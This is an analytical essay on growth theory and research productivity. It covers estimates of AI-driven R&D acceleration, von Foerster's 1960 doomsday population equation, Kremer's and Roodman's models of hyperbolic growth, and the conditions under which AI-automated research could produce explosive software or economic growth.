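AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so the research input consists of people and computing. Laboratories have expanded both at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

Suppose efficiency rises sixfold a year, research staff grow 50% and research computing grows fourfold. The staff and computing figures are invented. We can combine these two inputs with a formula that *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) discusses, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

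| What counts as research input | Yearly growth of the input | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 1.5-fold | 4.4 |
| Computing alone | 4-fold | 1.3 |
| Both, combined by the formula | 2.3-fold | 2.1 |

The same progress gives an r from 1.3 to 4.4, depending on which research inputs are counted. Counting only staff gives 4.4. Even the estimate that combines labour and computing is too high for predicting what would happen if only the number of researchers grew. With computing fixed, each doubling of labour raises the combined input by just 0.55 of a doubling, so r for adding researchers alone is about 1.2.

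This makes the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning hard to use, because they count authors but not their computers. The chess estimate counts tests, which mainly measures computing and leaves out the programmers' work on deciding what to test.

Computing may also become more important as algorithms improve. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and validate. If so, an estimate based on staff alone would understate how much harder research has become, because growing computing budgets would have hidden some of the increase in difficulty.

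The formula also assumes that labour's exponent stays at 0.55 however many researchers share each computer. If people and computing complement each other more strongly, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. It also quotes Epoch AI's view that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly the two inputs complement each other.

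Historical data can't show the separate effects of computing and researchers while both keep rising together. An experiment could, either by giving similar teams different amounts of computing or by changing the number of researchers while keeping computing fixed. Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments instead of more analysis of past trends.

### When AI is part of the research input

AI agents would make such experiments easier, since a laboratory can run 10 or 10,000 copies of the same agent with the same computing budget for tests. The evidence from 2026 on how AI affects research comes mainly from observing a company at work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, staffing and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate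 that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR writes that even the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

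Tadepalli disputes the 80% share attributed to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing didn't explain the acceleration, but computing for experiments is a separate input. When researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra computing cuts AI's share to less than half. Under the formula, doubling both labour and research computing doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%.

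We also cannot infer β from a faster pace alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as finding no strong diminishing returns so far. But acceleration is compatible with substantial diminishing returns if research input grows fast enough, even in a field improving so quickly that we might expect them to show within a year. With a β of 0.7, a sixfold gain in efficiency over a year would cut research productivity by a factor of 3.5, but progress would still speed up if research input rose more than 3.5-fold in the same year.

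To estimate r, we would need to know how much research input the AI systems added. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's claim that its AI model Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development. Counting only human staff therefore leaves out a large and probably growing part of the input, which would make r look too high. We can't use the 26% figure to correct the count, because it doesn't measure how many additional researchers Claude is equivalent to.

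## The 1960 doomsday equation and the link between population and ideas

When AI systems do research, better technology adds to research input. A similar loop existed long before computers, because better farming fed more people and some of them made discoveries. World population is therefore the longest record in which to look for hyperbolic growth.

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that human population would approach infinity at about that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

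### Coalitions against nature

Let N be the population and a its growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. The simplest version, a = a0 − a1 N, gives logistic growth, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes fairly well.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people were different because they communicate. They put the argument in terms of game theory. Animals that can't communicate play against each other, but people can form larger and larger coalitions until the whole population is in effect one player with nature as its opponent. A bigger coalition may be better at removing dangers and improving living conditions, so the growth rate should rise with numbers:

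a = a0 N^(1/k)

dN/dt = a0 N^(1 + 1/k).

The total feedback exponent is 1 + 1/k, which is above 1 for any positive k. The population therefore becomes infinite at a finite date, t0, and the solution is

N = K/(t0 − t)^k,

where K is a constant. The growth rate is k/(t0 − t), so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

The coalition argument gives only the direction of the effect, not how strongly the growth rate responds to population size or what coalition members do that lets more of them survive.

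### The fit to two thousand years

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted the curve by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7% (root mean square). The uncertainty was 5.5 years either way for the date and 0.009 for the exponent k.

They had introduced the effect of numbers on growth as a weak one, but a k of 0.99 makes it strong. The total feedback exponent is then 2.01, so doubling the population doubles its per-person growth rate. The doubling time is always about half the time left before t0. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that, by the equation, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

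They also claimed that the formula would have worked in the past. With the evidence available in his time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but as they mentioned themselves, it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

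The close fit depended partly on the population estimates they used. The formula gives 95 million people for AD 1, but Kremer's 1993 study of the same pattern, *Population Growth and Technological Change*, uses an estimate of 170 million. The gap narrows to 15% by 1500. Researchers still dispute the early record, and Yakovenko's *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* finds that growth was exponential at first.

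### A serious equation and a joke

Von Foerster chose the exact day as a joke. According to a *Science* news story reproduced in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), he looked for a suitable date near the middle of the range and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday. The central estimate of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but its uncertainty of 5.5 years is too large to favor any particular day.

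The rest of the article has the same tone. It accepts the optimists' view that technology would always feed everyone, and concludes that our great-great-grandchildren will be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, it recommends a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to slightly more than two children. It adds that emigration into space would also help, provided that nobody was allowed to return.

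Contemporaries could tell that von Foerster didn't expect infinitely many people. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) explained that the equation was meant to draw attention to accelerating population growth. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who later discussed the article with him, gives a similar account in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). He writes that von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules was hopeless, and that people should limit their numbers before the planet's limits forced them to.

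In public, however, he defended the equation as though it were serious. *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) was among the first replies in *Science*, and more letters followed. The historian Alan MacEachern, who has read von Foerster's papers, reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that the journal sent von Foerster one letter that he mistook for an attack. He wrote a withering answer, learned at the last moment that the letter was itself a joke, and had to rewrite his reply before it went to print.

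Demographers made the more substantial objection that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This is true, but the formula doesn't require such a short doubling time until 2025. If a quarter of the population were women of childbearing age, each had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow 25% a year, a stricter limit that the formula doesn't exceed until 2022. So these biological limits rule out only the last few years of the curve, after its first six decades.

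The public health expert Harold Dorn was more dismissive. He predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but demonstrating it took about thirty years.

### What happened after 1960

The table compares the formula with the actual population, using Kremer's figures up to 1990. Each growth rate is the yearly average since the date in the row above.

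| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6.1 | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | about 7.8 | 6.8% | 1.2% |

For three decades the population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby lists follow-ups from *Science* in *Papers on World Population*, including "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date.

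But the last two columns show that growth had already stopped following the formula. The actual growth rate peaked in the 1960s and was clearly below the formula's in the 1980s. The total population was still above the curve then, because the lead it had gained in the 1950s and 1960s took years to disappear. The growth rate is therefore a better test of a hyperbolic law than the total, which can stay close to the curve long after the feedback has weakened.

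The predicted date, Friday, 13 November 2026, has now passed. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) uses United Nations data to put the current population at about 8.3 billion, which implies growth of roughly 1% a year since 2020. The formula gives 205 billion for the start of 2026. Even with the date moved 5.5 years later, to the end of its margin of error, and the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives about 33 billion people today.

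The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* in October 2026, called the failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating from exceptional circumstances. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Von Foerster's 1960 article does discuss smaller families, but as something governments would have to bring about. Its equation had no term for either possibility. It made the growth rate depend only on population size, without explaining why larger populations had grown faster, so it couldn't be used to predict when that pattern would end.

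### More people, more ideas

Kremer's study supplies the missing explanation by combining two older assumptions, one about food and one about inventions. (He writes p for population, but N is kept here, since p already stands for the total feedback exponent.)

The first assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. A fixed amount of land produces output

Y = A N^α,

where A is the level of technology and α is between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, doubling the number of workers on the same fields less than doubles the harvest. Output per person is A N^(α − 1), which falls as the population grows. When it is above subsistence, the population grows until it is back at that level. If this happens quickly, output per person is effectively constant, so

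A is proportional to N^(1−α), and N is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).

With an α of 2/3, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people, and nobody ends up richer.

The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Since ideas are nonrival, everyone can use each invention, and

dA/dt = d N A.

This is Romer's research equation with the whole population as research input. The growth rate of technology is d N. By the first assumption, the population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology:

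(dN/dt)/N = [1/(1−α)] × (dA/dt)/A = [d/(1−α)] N.

So the population's relative growth rate is proportional to its size, and dN/dt is proportional to N². This is the 1960 equation with k equal to 1, close to the fitted 0.99. Here the coalition is a community of inventors whose discoveries support more inventors.

Kremer's data go back a million years. In them, the population grew about half a percentage point faster per year for each additional billion people. The growth rate at a population near zero was indistinguishable from zero, as the model requires.

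The model applies to the world, or to any region that shares its technology. It doesn't imply that more populous countries advance faster. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was richer, because both could draw on inventions from everywhere and Belgium was better able to use them.

A more serious complication is that hungry people may invent less, so a larger population could mean fewer inventions, as the history of China and India might suggest. Kremer shows that with an α of 2/3, a sudden rise in population would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. In the model, the problem disappears over the long run. Population grows because technology has improved, so income stays at subsistence and each person remains as inventive as before.

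Taken literally, Kremer's equation also implies that population reaches infinity at a finite date, as he acknowledges in a footnote. In his fuller model, population takes time to adjust to new technology. As technology accelerates, population falls behind, incomes rise, and population growth slows once richer people have fewer children. The approximation dN/dt ∝ N² holds only while almost every gain in output goes into feeding more people.

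### Why strong diminishing returns may not prevent blow-up

The simple model sets φ to 1, the value that Jones's evidence counts against. Kremer therefore also used Jones's equation, dA/dt = d N A^φ, in which technology grows at the rate d N/A^(1−φ). Replacing A with N^(1−α) gives

growth rate of N ∝ N^(1 − (1−α)(1−φ)) = N^(1 − (1−α)β).

The total feedback exponent is one higher, 2 − (1−α)β. Population becomes infinite at a finite date if (1−α)β is below 1.

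If φ is 0, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The population's growth rate in Kremer's model is then proportional to N^α, or N^(2/3), so it still rises as the population grows, and the singularity remains. Percentage improvements get harder to find, but each one feeds enough additional people to more than make up for the added difficulty.

In the idea production function, the research input L is now the population, which rises by 1/(1−α) percent when A rises by 1%. This 1/(1−α) is the exponent η in the earlier condition for blow-up, rη > 1. The quantity 1−α is land's share of output, roughly what landowners would receive as rent. The smaller that share is, the more people a given improvement can support. If α is 2/3, for example, η is 3, so a 1% rise in A raises the population by 3%. The condition for blow-up becomes r > 1−α, which means that r,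 the returns to research, must exceed land's share.

The table shows how long a population that starts out growing at 1% a year takes to become infinite.

| β | Land's share 1/3 | Land's share 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 years | 100 years |
| 1 | 150 years | 111 years |
| 2 | 300 years | 125 years |
| 3.1 | never | 145 years |

The last row uses the β that Bloom and colleagues measured for the American economy. With a land share of one third, (1−α)β is 1.03, just enough to prevent a singularity. With a share of one tenth, the product is 0.31, and the singularity comes only 45 years later than it would without diminishing returns.

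Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of land's share of output in a poor farming economy. Landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's crop, and even very poor economies also produced clothing, shelter and processed food, which need less land. He uses one tenth as an example in a version of the model that includes capital. In that version, tools and buildings can grow with the population, so land is the only fixed input.

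The threshold is a share of 0.32, so any value noticeably below Kremer's upper estimate allows blow-up. That seems to favour the explosive case, although a β measured in the modern United States may not apply well to Bronze Age farmers. Even the case without blow-up is close to the boundary, since each doubling of the population lowers its growth rate by only about 2%, which makes growth almost exponential.

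Neither version of the last row matches history very well. Kremer's estimates of the exponent in the growth rate range from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the method and on whether he includes the years after 1960. With a β of 3.1, the two versions give exponents of −0.03 and 0.69. To get an exponent of 1 with that β, doubling the population would have to more than double the rate of discovery, so λ would have to be above 1. This could have happened if larger populations allowed more specialisation and closer contact between inventors, as the economist Simon Kuznets believed. Economists usually assume the opposite, putting λ below 1 because of duplicated effort.

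Kremer's own calculation also gives a λ above 1. He assumed that the modern economy was growing steadily, with productivity rising 2% a year and population 1%, and combined this with the historical exponent of 1. With a land share of one third, this gives a φ of 2/5 and a λ of 6/5, so β is 0.6 and r is 2, about six times the value Bloom and colleagues found. Most of the difference arises because Kremer counted people as research input, whereas Bloom and colleagues counted research effort, which grew about five times as fast. Counting people is probably better for a period without professional researchers, but for the twentieth century it leaves out the rising share of the population in research and so overestimates r.

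### Could knowledge have accelerated without more people?

The match between population and its growth rate doesn't prove that more people made technology accelerate. Technology might have accelerated by itself and raised population. If population has no effect on invention, λ is 0 and dA/dt = d A^φ. Kremer calculates that φ would then have to be 4, if land's share is one third, for the population's growth rate to be proportional to N.

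If φ were 4, the growth rate of technology would be proportional to A³, so a doubling of A, which Kremer says had occurred since the Second World War, would have made growth eight times as fast. The modern record rules this out, because growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century and then by much less during the twentieth. Kremer finds it more plausible that research needs people than that φ was 4 until recently and then fell below 1. He adds that science has become more systematic, which should have made one discovery more likely to lead to another.

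### Regions that the sea cut off

These explanations are hard to tell apart using a single world history, so Kremer looked for places with separate histories. As the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. For thousands of years almost no technology passed between them. If the regions started with the same technology and population density, the larger ones would have had more inventors and should have advanced faster. The last column of the table gives the densities that Kremer's simple model predicts when fitted to the Old World.

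| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | |

By 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. Archaeological finds show that Tasmanians had once made bone tools and then lost the skill. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea had cut them off.

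If size had no effect and all orders were equally likely, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order once in 24 times, or once in 120 with Flinders Island included. That is suggestive, but the sample is tiny, and some orders may have been more likely than others. A larger landmass also tends to have more kinds of plants and animals that people can domesticate, which would produce the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference. The regions also differed in climate and in how long people had lived there.

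Population densities give some further support. Australia has over a hundred times the land of Tasmania but was about as sparsely populated. The Old World has eleven times the land of Australia and was more than 150 times as densely populated. Hyperbolic growth would produce this pattern, because a small population stays on the flat part of the curve for a very long time while a large one reaches the steep part.

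But to match the Old World's 4.85 people per square kilometre in 1500, the model needs a feedback constant about six times the one Kremer estimates from world population. With that constant, the Old World would have been growing by almost 1.4% a year in 1500, when Kremer's figure for the world is 0.25%, and its population would have become infinite around 1573. Kremer acknowledges that the constant is too high, and suggests that the starting population may have been larger than he assumed, or that technology spread slowly within the Old World. The comparison therefore supports the general claim that larger populations advanced faster more strongly than it supports this particular equation.

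## Whether history shows hyperbolic growth, and why population growth slowed

Until about 1800, better technology mostly increased the number of people rather than their incomes, so population is a reasonable measure of the level of technology in that period. Since then incomes have risen as well, which makes total output the better measure. Researchers disagree about whether population and output have followed a single law of accelerating growth or gone through a few periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last.

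### One law with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, makes the most careful case for a single law. He combined estimates of population and income to get gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. With Y for gross world product, his model is roughly

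dY/dt = s Y^(1+B) + δY + random shocks,

where s, B and δ are constants that he estimates from the data. The shocks carry forward, so a plague that shrinks the economy also slows the growth that follows.

The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The total feedback exponent is therefore 1.55, and each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. This feedback is weaker than in the 1960 equation, where each doubling of population doubled the growth rate, but any B above zero is enough for a singularity. In projections starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman's less technical account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), gives a 95% range of 16 years either way. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had found a similar date for both population and output, 2052 plus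 or minus ten years.

Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each figure from the earlier ones. If the model were right, the actual values would be spread evenly across the range of its forecasts. Instead, output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. The four figures since 1990 were all low. The model therefore underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimated recent growth. When Roodman fitted the same model to population alone, the median date moved to 2175, presumably because population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

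### A few exponential phases

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed the main alternative in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), which describes the last two million years of world output as three exponentials.

| Phase | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
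| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's formula allows each transition to be sharp or gradual. It gives a sharp transition to farming, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The transition to industry is very gradual, which is why industry becomes dominant only in 2020.

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three, so we should expect a closer fit. The hyperbola in his comparison also had no random shocks.

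The recent slowdown in growth is a problem for Hanson's phases as well as for the hyperbola. In his model, 2020 is halfway through the transition from farming to industry, and growth is at the average of the two rates, about 5.5% a year, and still rising. By Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double after 2000, which is less than 4% a year.

Hanson suggested that a fourth phase might begin within a century, with output doubling every week or two. He assumed that the next jump in the growth rate would be about as large as the earlier ones, which is a lot to infer from so few jumps. The same method, applied to how much the economy grows in each phase, put the start of the fourth phase in 1976 or 1996.

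### How much the early figures can show

Both models rely on figures for ancient times that are mostly guesses. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He examined several other datasets, including archaeological ones, and found very little support for a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution. He concluded that a one-off transition around that time fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does.

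The early acceleration in population growth depends heavily on the estimate for AD 1. In Kremer's study, world population is about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and roughly 420 million in 1500. Average growth therefore rises from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.060% a year after it. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, one and a half times as high, average growth instead falls from 0.042% to 0.033% a year.

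Roodman tested his result by making all the early figures much lower or much higher, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it does little to check the effect of errors at single dates, which can turn acceleration into deceleration.

The problem is worse for the period before 10,000 BC. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, points out that the usual source, a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, assumed that people spread over an ever larger area and lived ever more densely within it. Those two assumptions alone produce accelerating growth. Birchenall also found that the evidence for hyperbolic growth depended heavily on including the modern figures. A constant growth rate for each of three periods fitted the whole record very well: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% until 300 years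 ago and 0.7% since then.

Birchenall then used a test that doesn't need a population series. Large populations accumulate more genetic diversity, and Africans are the most genetically diverse people, which suggests that Africa had the largest population before farming. Yet farming began later there than in other regions. Sub-Saharan Africa also had more people than the Americas in the centuries before 1500, but fewer cities. Both comparisons count against the idea that larger populations invent more, and weaken the support it gets from Kremer's comparison of regions separated by the sea. The genetic evidence isn't decisive, because genetic diversity also depends on how old a population is.

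Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (a B of 1). This is too narrow, because growth with a B of 0.55 also reaches infinity in finite time. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. Allowing smaller values of B makes the hyperbolic hypothesis harder to reject, but also harder to confirm, since a weaker acceleration is more difficult to detect in poor data.

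In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He argued that discarding them doesn't favour separate phases, because it also removes some of the main evidence against continuous acceleration. In the remaining period, since 1500, growth kept accelerating for centuries, and three exponentials fit that pattern badly. He added that the phases seem natural mainly because people are used to thinking of the agricultural and industrial revolutions as distinct events.

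Christiano seems right about the period after 1500, and Garfinkel about the period before it. Growth accelerated for several centuries before the recent slowdown, but the data aren't good enough to show that it followed the same law for ten thousand years.

### A hyperbola that began around 1700

The physicist Victor Yakovenko's analysis falls between the two views. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), he plotted 1/N against time, where N is the population, using data up to 2023. Under hyperbolic growth, N = K/(t0 − t), so 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t0. Any departure from hyperbolic growth is then easy to see as a bend in the line.

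From 10,000 BC to 3000 BC, he found roughly exponential growth with a time constant of 2,800 years, the time the population took to multiply by e (about 2.7). From then until about 1700, growth accelerated slightly, on a curve that would have reached infinity only in 3130. Around 1700 the yearly increase quadrupled, and the population began to follow a much steeper hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030. If the older curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today.

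On this account, the law proposed by von Foerster and his colleagues holds for the last three centuries but not for the seventeen before. The early part of the analysis deserves less confidence, though, because its database fills the gaps between old estimates by interpolation. Roodman avoided that database because interpolated points look like evidence but add no new information.

After 2000, the plot of 1/N bends away from the straight line. Yakovenko fits the bend with a curve on which population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The fall mirrors the earlier rise only because he chose a nearly symmetrical curve. The United Nations already estimates the population at about 8.3 billion, above his maximum, although he fitted slightly lower World Bank figures. The United Nations expects population to peak in the mid-2080s.

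### Where the loop broke

The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Women had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

To see what this did to the feedback loop, take the idea production function with the population N as research input:

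dA/dt = d N^λ A^φ.

As long as people had as many children as they could feed, population N was proportional to A^η, so the total feedback exponent was φ + λη. With Kremer's calibration (φ = 2/5, λ = 6/5 and η = 3), the exponent equals 4, far above the threshold of 1.

After births fell, better technology (A) still raised output, but higher output no longer increased the population (N). With η at zero, the exponent falls from 4 to φ = 2/5. Technology then keeps growing steadily only if something else keeps research input growing. If the population grows by 1% a year, the steady rate λn/(1 − φ) is 2%, the modern figure that Kremer chose his exponents partly to match. The same research equation can therefore produce either hyperbolic or steady growth, depending on how births respond to income.

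Once the population stopped growing to absorb each improvement in A, most of the improvement went into income per person. World output accelerated over ten thousand years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth theory and the fall in births can together explain both facts.

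This explanation accounts less well for the constant rate. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. The formula implies that falling population growth should eventually have slowed income growth. It didn't, apparently because more education and a rising share of people in research offset the decline, as Jones found for the period since 1950. Roodman treats the steady growth as a puzzle and doesn't rule out that it is a pause of a century or two in a longer acceleration.

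One might object that research needs money as well as people, and the world has far more money than it had in 1960. Roodman's theoretical model allows for this by letting output pay for research directly. He recalculates the β of Bloom and colleagues for this case and gets 4.0, so diminishing returns are very strong. Production in his example is

Y = A × (capital × people × skills)^0.3,

with natural resources fixed. If capital, people and skills all grow in step with output, then Y is proportional to A × Y^0.9, and so to A^10. Because 10 is greater than 4, growth still explodes. If the number of people no longer responds, Y is proportional to A × Y^0.6, or A^2.5. Since 2.5 is less than 4, growth slows down. Even when money pays for the research, then, the fall in births can be enough to end the explosion.

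### Resource limits and lifespans

After 1968, incomes rose while births fell. This is nearly the opposite of what happens in the models of Malthus and his successors, where population stops growing when food runs short, incomes fall and more people die. Some writers have expected growth to end this way, because the world runs out of resources.

A shortage of fossil fuels can't explain the slowdown either, because people were burning more of them than ever while it took place. Yakovenko attributes the acceleration around 1700 to the use of fossil fuels, and finds that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population until 2000. The relation then broke down because population growth slowed while carbon dioxide kept rising. Half of the increase in carbon dioxide between 1700 and 2023 came after 1987.

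Yakovenko suggests another limit, the human lifespan. On his hyperbola, the time population took to grow by a factor of e had shrunk from 300 years to less than a lifetime, and he argues that it couldn't shrink much further. But a population can grow much faster than 2% a year if people have enough children. The biological limit on births wouldn't have stopped the 1960 curve until the 2020s, half a century after growth began to slow.

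Resources could still limit growth in the future. When Roodman simulated an economy that uses up natural resources, output shot up as before and then collapsed to almost nothing. He hopes this is unrealistic, since people would presumably change their behaviour before then. The simulation shows that a model with accelerating growth need not predict infinite output.

### Machines that could replace the missing researchers

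The blogger Scott Alexander, drawing on a conversation with Christiano, explained how the link between output and the number of inventors broke. For most of history, more output meant more food, more people and so more inventors. The Industrial Revolution replaced some of the missing workers with machines, but a tractor that can plough a field can't invent a better tractor. A rich society can still raise research input by sending more of its people to university, but only until everyone suited to research is doing it.

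If AI systems could do research, people could again turn rising output into more researchers, without waiting for children to be born and grow up. Alexander concluded that hyperbolic growth could then resume, at least until something else became scarce, even if the AI systems weren't much smarter than people.

Such machines would make η positive again. But growth would explode only if λη exceeded β, and β may be larger for future technology than it was for farming.

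How strongly history supports Alexander's argument depends on what caused the earlier acceleration. If growth accelerated because larger populations had more ideas, machines that produce ideas could plausibly have the same effect. If the acceleration came from a single transition around the Industrial Revolution, with causes such as new institutions or cheap energy, history is much weaker evidence of what more researchers would do.

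## When AI does the research: conditions for explosive growth

The quickest feedback loop between AI and AI research needs no new chips. A company runs automated researchers on the chips it already has, they find better algorithms, and those algorithms let the same chips run more researchers.

### Better software on the same chips

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. Research input then rises by 1% whenever software improves by 1%, so η is 1. The earlier condition for blow-up, rη > 1, therefore becomes r > 1, or λ > β.

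The table assumes that AI does all the research, that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling of S takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Months until S is 1,024 times as high | Months until S is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% longer | 148 | never |
| 0.8 | 7% longer | 84 | never |
| 1 | the same | 60 | never |
| 1.4 | 13% shorter | 35 | 46 |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 | 20.5 |

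If the number of researchers stayed constant, the same 1,024-fold improvement would take 37 years. With the loop, it comes much sooner, even when r is well below 1 and growth keeps slowing down. The long-run outcomes for r = 0.8 and r = 1.4 are opposite, but the thousandfold improvement arrives only about four years apart in the two cases.

The value of r will also change over time. Forethought expects it to drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits, which would make accelerating growth only one part of an S-curve. In that case, an r above 1 today would mean that progress speeds up for a while, and for longer if the limits are further away.

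### Machines in production and in research

Aghion, Jones and Jones gave the first thorough treatment of such loops in growth theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They describe both production and research as collections of tasks, each performed by either a person or a machine.

Suppose first that machines do every task in production. Extra machines normally add less and less to output because there are too few people to work with them. Once people aren't needed, doubling the machines doubles output, so Y = A K, where K is the stock of machines and other capital. Output then grows at the rate

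g + sA − δ,

where g is the growth rate of technology, s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. If g is 2%, s is 20%, δ is 5% and A starts at 0.3, output grows 3% a year. After 35 years A has doubled and output grows 9% a year, and after 70 years it grows 21% a year. Technology improves at the same steady 2% throughout, but output grows double-exponentially.

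If people still make the goods but machines do all the research, then dA/dt = K A^φ. Better technology raises output, which pays for more research machines. Aghion and colleagues show that A becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is above 0. This is equivalent to β below 1, the same condition as in the software case. Here, machines bought out of rising output take the place of better software.

For the American economy, where β is about 3, automating research in this way would not be enough. Aghion and colleagues compare the difficulty to fishing, where AI might be a better fisherman but "would not change what is in the pond". They add that AI could remove a different obstacle, which is that human researchers spend more and more years learning what others have discovered. A machine might be able to absorb far more of it. If this obstacle is part of the reason β is high, β could fall when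 machines take over research.

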